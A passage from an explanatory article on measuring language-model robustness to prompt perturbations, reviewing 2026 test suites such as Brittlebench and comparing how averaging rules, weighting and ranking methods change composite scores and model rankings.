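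Gu and colleagues advise against averaging over different kinds of benchmark. That advice applies equally to their own five tests, two of which remove the image for opposite purposes.

Other medical composite scores also need to be read alongside their component results. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues that combined five areas of clinical reasoning into one score for each of 21 models. The scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Every model had a failure rate above 80% on differential diagnosis, which means listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, but failure rates were below 40% on naming the final diagnosis. A score of 0.78 would give a doctor little warning that the model often fails at the start of a case.

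Even the result of a single test can be too coarse. *Stress-testing medical large language models* breaks down the results for 40 cases with contradictory information. In five of them, GPT-5 was the only one of four models to abandon a correct judgement. A reader can examine those five cases for a common cause, which would be impossible with only a failure rate.

The medical robustness score can be a starting point for comparing models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their scores differ by only 0.011, and f1 accounts for 0.009 of that. In the accuracies used to compute f1, the main difference is on JAMA, where GPT-5 lost 3.7 points without images and Gemini lost 9.9. The next step would be to check how often Gemini declined to answer.

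## Test suites of 2026 that vary many perturbations at once

Several test suites from 2026 apply many perturbations to the same questions. The results can show which kinds of change affect a model and whether the ranking of models depends on the wording of the test.

### Fifteen perturbations on six benchmarks

In Brittlebench, which came out in March 2026, Romanou and colleagues used 15 perturbations in four groups. None of them reorders the answer options.

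| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, dropped stop words (such as "of"), spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt |
| Context | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewording |

They applied these to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested two commercial models and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For the open-weight models, they took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The commercial models had to reply with a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

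The table gives baseline accuracy and the average accuracy drop in points, for prompts without worked examples. A negative drop is a gain.

| Model | Baseline | Word-level | Padding | Context | Paraphrasing | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.4% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.3 |
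| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.2% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 2.0 | 6.4 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.1 | −1.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6% | 1.6 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Word-level changes lowered the accuracy of every model. Padding lowered accuracy more than any other change for five of the six open-weight models, but had almost no average effect on the commercial ones. Claude lost 1.9 points when padded with quotation marks but gained 1.5 with spaces and 1.0 with line breaks, so its average barely changed. Four of the open-weight models did slightly better on paraphrased questions, perhaps because GPT-4o had paraphrased them into more standard language.

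GPT-5's largest drop was 9.3 points, on inputs with typos. The size of the drop depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's largest word-level drop was 4.1 to 17.2 points.

They also conclude that worked examples in the prompt raise accuracy but make models more brittle. Their averages only partly support the claim about brittleness. With worked examples, Qwen3-4B's accuracy drop from padding grew from 5.4 to 8.2 points, but the drop over all 15 perturbations shrank for four of the six open-weight models.

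### The 12% drop and the 63% of changed rankings

The paper on *perturber* cites three results from Brittlebench: accuracy fell by up to 12%, a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases, and phrasing accounted for up to half of a model's performance variance. The accuracy and variance claims match the abstract that Romanou and colleagues published in March, but the ranking claim does not.

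The 12% appears to be the largest loss from padding in prompts with worked examples, 12.8 points. That loss must come from a single kind of padding, because no model lost more than 8.2 points on average over the three kinds. Typical losses were much smaller, averaging between 1.1 and 4.0 points over all 15 perturbations in prompts without worked examples.

The 63% is the share of cases in which the ranking of the six open-weight models on a benchmark changed, meaning that at least one model moved. Six models form 15 pairs, so if each changed ranking had only one swap between neighbours, about 4% of pairs would have reversed (0.63 / 15).

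The rank correlations show that the changes were usually larger than that. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, and swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. When the prompts had no worked examples, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for line breaks. Typos therefore typically changed the ranking about as much as three separate swaps between neighbours, which would give 0.83.

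The three weakest of these models had baselines within 1.8 points of each other, so a different sample of questions might also have reordered them. The 63% is therefore good evidence against ranking close competitors on one wording of a test, but much weaker evidence against ranking models that are 20 points apart that way.

### Question difficulty and sensitivity to phrasing

To explain the third figure, arrange a model's results in a grid with a row for each question and a column for each version of the prompt. A right answer is 1 and a wrong answer is 0. Some of the variation comes from hard questions, which the model gets wrong in most versions, and some comes from questions that it gets right in one version and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two:

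total variance = variance of the question averages + average variance within a question

brittleness score = average variance within a question / total variance

Here is the calculation for two invented questions in two versions:

| | Original | With typos | Question average | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The mean of the four scores is 0.75, so their total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Each question's average is 0.25 from the mean, so the variance due to difficulty is 0.0625. The average variance within a question is 0.125. These two parts add up to the total variance of 0.1875. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or 67%.

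Other patterns of four scores show what this measure can detect:

| Question 1 (original, typos) | Question 2 (original, typos) | Accuracy | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 50%, then 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50%, then 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 100%, then 0% | 100% |

The score detects two changes in the second pattern that cancel out in the accuracy. But it has the same value in the third pattern, where the typos made every right answer wrong. Telling the two patterns apart also requires the accuracy drop.

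In most of the open-weight models, perturbations accounted for roughly half of the variance, and in the commercial models for more than about a quarter. This does not mean that phrasing determines half of a model's accuracy or half of the gap between two models. A more intuitive quantity is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a question give different results, one right and one wrong. If a share p of a question's versions are right, the variance within it is p(1 − p) and the chance of a disagreement is 2p(1 − p). Averaging over the questions gives

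chance of disagreement = 2 × brittleness score × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

One model can change between right and wrong almost three times as often as another with the same brittleness score. With a brittleness score of 50%, the chance of such a change is 25% for a model with 50% accuracy but 9% for one with 90% accuracy.

Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so their estimate of sensitivity to phrasing also includes random variation between runs. They therefore describe it as an upper bound. They also note that a harsher set of perturbations would raise every model's sensitivity score, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set.

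In the same calculation for benchmarks, perturbations accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty accounted for most of it on the other four. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these two benchmarks and so differ mainly in robustness. For GPQA, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation, because its questions are very hard for small models. A model that made a new random guess on each of the 16 versions of every question would have a brittleness score of about 94%.

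### Combined edits, reasoning and generated code

Real prompts often contain more than one flaw. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions and found that some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, much more than any single perturbation did. The order in which the two were applied also mattered.

Reasoning helped only slightly. They gave Claude three of the most damaging word-level perturbations, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, and with reasoning from 93.0% to 90.6%. The drop was therefore 2.4 points instead of 2.8. (These accuracies are higher than in the main results, partly because the comparison left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer.)

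Some of the largest drops in the paper's revised version are on HumanEval, a programming test. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the errors into their code. For example, after a perturbation split words in the prompt, one program contained "numbe r" instead of "number" and could not run, although its logic was sound. A programmer would still have to fix that program, but the result is weak evidence of whether the models understood the task.

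On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. The baseline is suspiciously low, since Phi-3-mini, a much smaller and older model, scored 83.7% on GSM8K in the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues. The test's prompt format or answer extraction may have lowered Qwen3-32B's score by many points even before the padding was added.

### Seven families with five levels of severity

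In August 2026, Golsefid used fewer problems but graded the perturbations by severity, as ImageNet-C does for photographs. The suite starts from the 100 school mathematics problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on. A language model generated 5,673 altered versions, and automatic checks rejected 1,200, leaving 4,473 tests.

A version's level depends on the change that it actually contains. If the generator aims for level 3 but changes only enough text for level 2, the version counts as level 2. For five of the families, the level comes from a measure of how much text has changed:

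magnitude = 1 − 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the combined length of the original and altered texts. If a problem has 200 characters and the perturbation inserts another 100, M is 200 and T is 500, so the magnitude is 0.2. The formula measures the amount of change, not the difficulty, so a long harmless addition can have a greater magnitude than one misleading word.

The other two families need different scales. Conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a false command from an "Administrator". The knowledge boundary family makes problems unanswerable, and its levels are five kinds of obstacle: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, an invented entity and an impossible premise.

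Each test gets a score. For the six families that preserve the answer, this is 1 if the number is right and 0 if it is wrong. For unanswerable problems, a language model grades the response as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, depending on how clearly it recognises the problem. Golsefid then calculates two averages for any group of tests:

accuracy = sum of scores / number of tests

stability = sum of (score × magnitude) / sum of magnitudes

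If a model passes two tests with magnitudes of 0.1 and 0.2 and fails one with a magnitude of 0.5, its accuracy is 67%. Its stability is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375, because it failed on the most heavily changed text.

The four models, all released before 2026, were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model. The table shows their baseline accuracy and their stability in each family.

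| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Noisy input | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Longer context | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |
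| Unanswerable problems | 0.695 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.768 |

The stability scores preserve the baseline order of the models in only four of the seven families, though Golsefid writes that the order is preserved. Phi-4-mini overtakes GPT-4o mini when the problem has irrelevant sentences or a longer context, and it comes first on unanswerable problems.

All tests are derived from the same 100 problems. If only those problems are counted as independent, the gap between Phi-4-mini and GPT-4o mini is about two standard errors when the context is longer, and less than one when irrelevant sentences are added. The first reversal is therefore reasonably credible, but the second could easily be noise.

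The ranking on unanswerable problems may have more to do with the form of the responses. The prompt asked every model for a final number, which discourages refusals. The two higher-ranked models, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini, showed their working, where they could mention a missing fact, while o4-mini and Gemini gave only the answer. GPT-4o mini also graded all the responses for this family, including its own.

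A model's collapse point, the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its baseline, needs similar caution. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, with GPT-4o mini collapsing at level 2, Phi-4-mini at level 4 and the other two at level 5. On unanswerable problems, Phi-4-mini collapsed at level 5 and the others at level 3. But Phi-4-mini was worse at ordinary mathematics, so its threshold was 58%, compared with 78% for o4-mini. That is a poor reason to use a lower threshold for unanswerable problems.

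### Synonyms and sentence structure

Both suites include rewording but don't isolate which part of the wording matters most. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared changes of vocabulary with changes of sentence structure on 23 models. For the vocabulary changes, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For the structural changes, a grammar program found sentences that allowed a particular change, such as from active to passive, and Llama-3.3-70B rewrote them.

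| Benchmark | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, structure | Rank correlation, synonyms | Rank correlation, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (clinical guidelines, out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

In SQuAD, a model has to find the answer in a passage of text. AMEGA consists of open medical questions about 20 cases.

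The rank correlation here is Kendall's tau, which depends on the number of pairs of models that change places. Ignoring ties,

share of reversed pairs = (1 − tau) / 2

The 23 models form 253 pairs. A tau of 0.98 means that about 1% of the pairs, or two or three, switched order, and a tau of 0.87 means that about 6.5%, or 16 pairs, did. Still, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD when words were replaced with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th when sentence structure was changed.

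When words were replaced with synonyms, MMLU scores fell the most on average, but the ranking of models on MMLU also changed the least, because most models lost similar amounts. A large average drop therefore doesn't show how much a leaderboard will change.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on an abstract grasp of language. The difference on MMLU is clear, but their published example suggests another reason for it. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the right answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the distractor "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". Llama-3.3-70B replaced these established terms despite instructions to preserve specialist terminology, and a student who knew Maslow's theory might hesitate over the new versions. The structural change in the same example was also smaller, because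 it left all four options as they were.

They also report that larger models were less robust on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in accuracy from synonyms. Much of this may be because small models score low and have little accuracy to lose. The last column shows what share of its margin above chance (25%) each model lost.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop with synonyms | Share of margin lost |
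|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2% | 8.4 points | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 points | 21% |

By this measure, the largest models in these two families were more robust than the smaller ones. In the Gemma family, the share was between 18% and 20% for all four models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models also tended to lose less.

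### One name for different edits

The two studies appear to disagree about how much changing the vocabulary lowers scores. In the revised version of Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.8 points on average when GPT-4o reworded the questions with different vocabulary. Kostić and colleagues found that the same model lost 9.3 points on MMLU when the items were reworded with synonyms. Both perturbations could be called "lexical paraphrasing", but Romanou and colleagues had each question paraphrased, while Kostić and colleagues had the whole item rewritten, including the answer options. The first figure is also an average over six benchmarks, while the second comes from one.

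*perturber*, a tool that IBM Research released in October 2026, addresses inconsistent names. It defines 68 perturbations in 11 families, one of which contains only the unchanged text. Some families, such as typos and padding, resemble those in Brittlebench. Others cover letters that look alike but have different computer codes, typographic conventions such as date formats, and the structure of machine-readable data.

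The catalogue states what each perturbation does and which settings it accepts. "Typos", for instance, makes random changes to characters, while "realistic typos" imitates keyboard slips and common misspellings. Most perturbations follow fixed rules and always produce the same output from the same text, settings and seed (a number that controls the random choices). Sixteen, mainly paraphrases, need a language model, and their output may vary between runs. The tool also offers ten perturbations from the original Brittlebench software, so researchers can compare the two versions of an edit directly.

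To check whether the perturbations preserve meaning, the tool's developer had Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The judge could approve a perturbation because it had changed almost nothing, so the check also measures how many characters changed. Formatting, typographic conventions and padding preserved the meaning in every judged pair, and word-level changes did so in 74%. On average, perturbations that should preserve meaning did so in 67% of pairs, compared with 15% for those that deliberately change the task.

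That gap shows that the judge can tell the two kinds apart, but a 67% average is low for a catalogue of invariance tests. The paper attributes the low scores for altered characters and added context to their design, and those for machine-readable data to too few examples. These explanations may be right, but they leave unclear what score would count against a perturbation. The judge also makes questionable decisions, such as accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". All the pairs come from six original texts, which the paper acknowledges is too few to validate each perturbation.

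Golsefid's approach is stricter because it checks every altered problem and discards those that fail. A catalogue can't replace that check, because the same edit may be harmless in one question and change the answer to another. Dropping "of" rarely matters in a history question, but Romanou and colleagues found that dropping such a word can make a mathematical relation ambiguous.

The same perturbations can also give different results when the rest of the test changes, as happened between the two versions of Brittlebench. The March version took the open-weight models' answers from the probabilities of the options. The revised version let the models reason first, then required them to put their answer between two markers. Qwen3-32B's baseline rose from 54.8% to 81.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 46.9% to 43.5%. All three Qwen models overtook both 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The Spearman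 correlation between the two baseline rankings is 0.14, compared with 0.63 for line breaks, the most disruptive perturbation in the ranking analysis.

Llama-3.1-8B's average drop from padding also changed, from 2.4 points in the March version to 9.5 in the revised version. The largest drop from padding rose from 12.8 points to 27.3, for Qwen3-8B with quotation marks and worked examples. Under the same conditions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below chance on tests that mostly offer four or five options. The model probably often failed to put an answer where the program looked for it. If so, much of its drop reflects a failure to follow the answer format.

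## How the choice of averaging rule changes the result

The studies covered so far changed different things, measured the effects in different units and combined the results in different ways.

| Study | What changed | What a sound model does | Unit | Rule for combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Photographs, corrupted in 15 ways | Keeps its classification | Error relative to AlexNet | Mean |
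| Asadi and colleagues | Image missing | Declines | Accuracy without images / accuracy with images | Mean over benchmarks |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | X-ray from another patient | Changes its answer only if the finding differs | Share of answers changed | One share minus the other |
| Cocchieri and colleagues | Seven versions of each question | Answers all seven correctly | Share of questions | One failure decides |
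| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Irrelevant statement added | Keeps its answer | Accuracy drop | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Up to five rounds of alterations | Answers correctly in each round | Share of initially right answers that fail | One failure decides |
| Gu and colleagues | Image, option order or options | Depends on the test | Fragility value | Mean of five tests |
| Romanou and colleagues | 15 changes to the text | Keeps its answer | Accuracy drop | Mean over changes and benchmarks |
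| Golsefid | Seven families of change | Keeps its answer, or reports that the problem is unanswerable | Score from 0 to 1 | Mean weighted by the amount of change |

Units limit which results a tester can combine. Averaging a 15-point accuracy drop with a 94% failure rate would be meaningless because the two figures are calculated over different sets of questions. Even when every result is on one scale, such as robustness values from 0 to 1, the tester has to choose an averaging rule.

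### What each rule assumes

Let r1 to rn be a model's robustness values on n tests.

| Rule | Calculation | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (r1 + … + rn) / n | Tests of similar weaknesses on the same scale |
| Weighted mean | w1 × r1 + … + wn × rn, with weights that add up to 1 | Conditions whose frequency or harm the tester knows |
| Geometric mean | (r1 × … × rn)^(1/n) | Ratios, and tests that a model must all do well on |
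| Worst case | Lowest of r1 to rn | Uses in which a single weakness can do serious harm |
| Mean rank | Mean of the model's positions on the n tests | Results in units that nobody can convert |

The mean lets a gain on one test offset an equal loss on any other. In a weighted mean, the weights chosen by the tester determine how large a gain is needed to offset a given loss. Of the two invented image classifiers that tied on the mean corruption error, model A misclassified 40% of noisy pictures and 45% of blurred ones, and model B misclassified 72% and 25%. If a camera's faulty pictures are noisy 80% of the time and blurred 20% of the time, the weighted error is 41% for A and 63% for B. With the proportions reversed, it is 44% for A and 34% for B. In each case, the weighted mean is the error rate to expect on that camera's faulty pictures.

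Uneven scores have a lower geometric mean than equal scores with the same arithmetic mean. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that make long videos, compares the scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 with the scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both sets have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335.

The geometric mean also solves a problem with the mean corruption error, which can rank models differently depending on the reference model. Changing the reference multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. For example, models A and B tie under both of the reference models used earlier.

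A weakness of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with a billionth. That keeps the calculation defined, but an organisation with one zero and two perfect scores would still get only 0.001. The index also rescales each measure so that the worst organisation gets exactly zero. An organisation could therefore score almost nothing overall because it came last by a tiny margin on one measure.

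The worst-case score is the lowest result, so higher results on other tests can't compensate for it. It suits a buyer who doesn't know which condition will occur, or who can't tolerate failure in any of them. But it ignores all the other results, and measurement noise lowers it on average. If a model's true robustness is 0.85 on each of five tests and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.05, the lowest result will average about 0.79. Adding another test can lower the score but never raise it.

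Ranks discard the size of every difference. A lead of one question and a lead of 50 both count as one place.

### Four rules applied to the medical tests

Gu and colleagues use only the mean. The other columns apply three more rules to the same robustness values, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Mean | Geometric mean | Worst test | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.877 | 2.0 |
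| o4-mini | 0.852 | 0.843 | 0.658 | 2.6 |
| o3 | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.758 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.683 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.820 | 0.814 | 0.667 | 3.8 |

The model o4-mini ranks second by its mean but last by its worst test, while o3 moves up from third to second. This happens because o4-mini has the best values on image removal and reordering, which raise its mean, but the worst value on image substitution.

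The substitution test is the worst test for every model except GPT-4o, so the worst-case score for four of the five models comes from only 40 questions. The two lowest-scoring models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differ by one result out of 120. The gap between o3 and o4-mini is larger, at 0.10, but its standard error is about 0.15 if all results are treated as independent. The worst-case scores are therefore too imprecise to justify preferring o3 yet, but they do justify running a larger substitution test.

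The geometric mean also puts o3 ahead of o4-mini, by less than 0.001. It differs little from the ordinary mean because no robustness value here is close to zero. Applying it to the fragility values would give GPT-4o and o4-mini perfect scores, since each has at least one fragility value of zero. A tester who uses a geometric mean therefore has to decide whether to apply it to robustness or fragility values.

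The ranks give the same order as the mean, but some of them depend on very small differences. On the questions that need the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks above GPT-5 and o3 because it got 65 answers right without the image and they each got 66.

GPT-4o ranks first under all four averaging rules. Its perfect values on two tests are flawed because they result from clipping and refusals, and no averaging rule can correct that.

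The choice of rule can also matter very little. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long texts, ranked 26 models by the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of three category scores. The arithmetic and geometric rankings each had a rank correlation of at least 0.995 with the ranking by harmonic mean, its default, and no model moved more than three places. The scores still differ. For category scores of 90, 90 and 30, the arithmetic mean is 70 and the harmonic mean is 54 (the paper prints 50.6).

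### Equal weights with unequal influence

A test on which all models do about equally well has almost no effect on their order, whatever its weight. In the medical study, fragility values differ by up to 0.34 between models on image substitution but by only 0.06 on reordering. Although each test makes up a fifth of the score, substitution can affect a model's rank much more.

One way to measure a test's influence is its share of the variation between models:

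share = covariance of the test's values with the models' totals / variance of the totals

The covariance is large when models with a high value on the test also tend to have a high total. The shares of all the tests add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Test | Range of fragility values | Share, all five models | Share without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removal | 0.07 | −5% | 38% |
| Questions that need the image | 0.22 | 37% | 18% |
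| Reordering | 0.06 | 3% | 14% |
| Option replacement | 0.07 | 11% | 9% |
| Image substitution | 0.34 | 55% | 21% |

With all five models, two tests account for 92% of the variation. Image removal's share is negative because GPT-4o has the highest fragility on that test and the lowest total. Without GPT-4o, image removal becomes the most influential test. The implicit weights therefore depend on which models are compared, even though the formula's weights stay the same.

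*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in the energy that models use. In the total energy for seven benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accounted for 27–36% of the variation, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, accounted for 3–7%. With the geometric mean, each benchmark accounted for 9–20%, closer to an equal share of about 14%. Energy figures can differ by large factors between benchmarks, and the geometric mean removes such differences. It would have much less effect on robustness values, which mostly lie between 0.65 and 1.

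A tester could instead divide each test's values by their spread before averaging. This gives the tests equal influence but magnifies noise. On the reordering test, the best and worst models differ by 11 answers out of 175, and after rescaling, that gap would count as much as the 34-point gap on image substitution.

Small changes to the stated weights can also alter the ranking. If the substitution test counted for 24% of the medical score instead of 20%, and the other four tests shared the rest equally, o3 would overtake o4-mini.

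### Better in both conditions and worse overall

Pooling all questions into one percentage weights each condition by its number of questions. This is harmless if every model answers the same questions, but it can reverse a comparison between models if they answer different numbers of questions in each condition. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Suppose a test has 400 mildly blurred images and 400 severely blurred ones, and the tester leaves out refusals. Model A answers every question, while model B refuses 300 of the questions about severely blurred images.

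| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 360 of 400 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Severe blur | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Pooled | 560 of 800 (70%) | 380 of 500 (76%) |

Model A is more accurate than model B in both conditions, but its pooled accuracy is 6 points lower because half of its answers are for severely blurred images, compared with a fifth of B's. Weighting the two conditions equally puts A ahead, with 70% to B's 62.5%.

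Equal weighting doesn't correct for differences in which questions the models answered, and model B may have answered the 100 easiest of the severe questions. Comparing the models only on questions both answered would remove that difference, and reporting the refusal rate would show how many questions that comparison leaves out. Gu and colleagues avoid the paradox in their image-removal test by giving the five scored models the same 1,884 questions and counting refusals as errors.

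### The worst case for each question

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced the HELM test suite in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* and applied a worst-case rule to individual questions. They tested 30 language models and made mild changes to each question, such as altering capitalisation and adding common misspellings. A model's robustness on a question was its worst performance across the altered versions, much like the strict rule for reordered answer options.

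Taking the worst case for each question is stricter than taking the worst perturbation. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and each of five perturbations makes it fail on 10 of those 90. Its accuracy is 80% under every perturbation, so the worst perturbation also gives 80%. The worst case for each question gives 80% if all five perturbations affect the same 10 questions, but 40% if each affects a different 10.

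The largest language model in HELM, TNLG v2 with 530 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories. Its worst-case score was 38.9%. Answering just one version of a question badly is enough to lower the worst-case score, so the 34-point drop doesn't measure the effect of a typical misspelling.

HELM's rule has an advantage over the medical robustness score because it measures performance under perturbation rather than the change in performance, so a model that declines every question scores zero. This also makes robustness depend on accuracy, which may explain part of the strong correlation Liang and colleagues found between the two.

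The name "worst case" is also too strong for a score based on a fixed list of changes. Liang and colleagues judged it infeasible at that scale to search for the most damaging change, which would have taken many more queries to each model. They applied substitution tests to only two datasets, for which other researchers had already written altered items with different right answers.

### Rankings that depend on other models

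In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only the order of the models on each task. HELM, for example, ranks models by win rate, which is how often a model beats another on the same task.

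Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the economics of voting, applies to the benchmarks that use only the order. With at least three models and tasks that can rank them in any way, no rule can meet three conditions at once:

- No single task dictates the result.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.

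Win rates violate the last condition, as an example with nine tasks from Zhang and Hardt shows.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after model D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before model D is added, models A and B tie with 10 wins each. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on six, so B ends up with 19 wins and A with 16 (the paper prints 17 for A). B now ranks first, although the order of A, B and C within each task has not changed.

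Averaging scores avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the scale of each task's scores. To measure that dependence, Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on the task but should not change their order. It has the same effect on the average as giving the task less weight, so the experiment shows how much changing the weights can alter the ranking.

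This sensitivity correlated with diversity, a measure of how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. On seven benchmarks that average scores, together with some artificial ones, the correlation was 0.96 when the change in ranking was measured by reversed pairs and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest move of a single model. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, including HELM's robustness ranking, sensitivity was measured by adding lower-ranked models, and the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

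Part of this trade-off is unavoidable, because the overall ranking depends on the weights unless every task ranks the models in the same order. The size of the effect is less certain, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes and usually let a task lose up to 99% of its weight. They also fitted their trend line with artificial benchmarks at the extremes, which may have raised the correlations. But even when no task could lose more than half of its weight, at least one model on OpenLLM, a leaderboard for open models, could move by 45% of the possible range, or about 45 places out of 100.

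This trade-off applies to robustness scores. A composite of ten kinds of typo will probably give a stable ranking, but it measures only one weakness. Including reordering, missing images and irrelevant information covers more weaknesses and also makes the ranking depend more on the weights.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) responds that the theorem's assumption is too broad. The theorem requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, whereas real measures follow patterns. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower. Comparing pairs of models by majority gives a consistent ranking if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction.

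They tested this on HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters. The pattern held in all subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41%. They also found that majorities can form a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three measures. Searching over sets of three measures, they found such cycles in 51 subjects. With average ranks, they found cases in 44 subjects where adding one model reversed the order of two others.

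Before combining rankings, testers can therefore check for the pattern that *Beyond Arrow* requires. The paper doesn't show that robustness tests usually have this pattern, because it studied other kinds of measures.

Win rates are harder to manipulate than mean or median scores. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median number needed was 22 under win rates, 13 under the mean score and 12 under the median score. For MMLU, it was 44.5 of 57 subjects under win rates and 16 under the mean. A very large gain on a few tasks can raise a mean, but each task can add only a limited number of wins. The same reasoning applies to a developer who trains a model on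 the perturbations in a robustness test.

### One number or a profile

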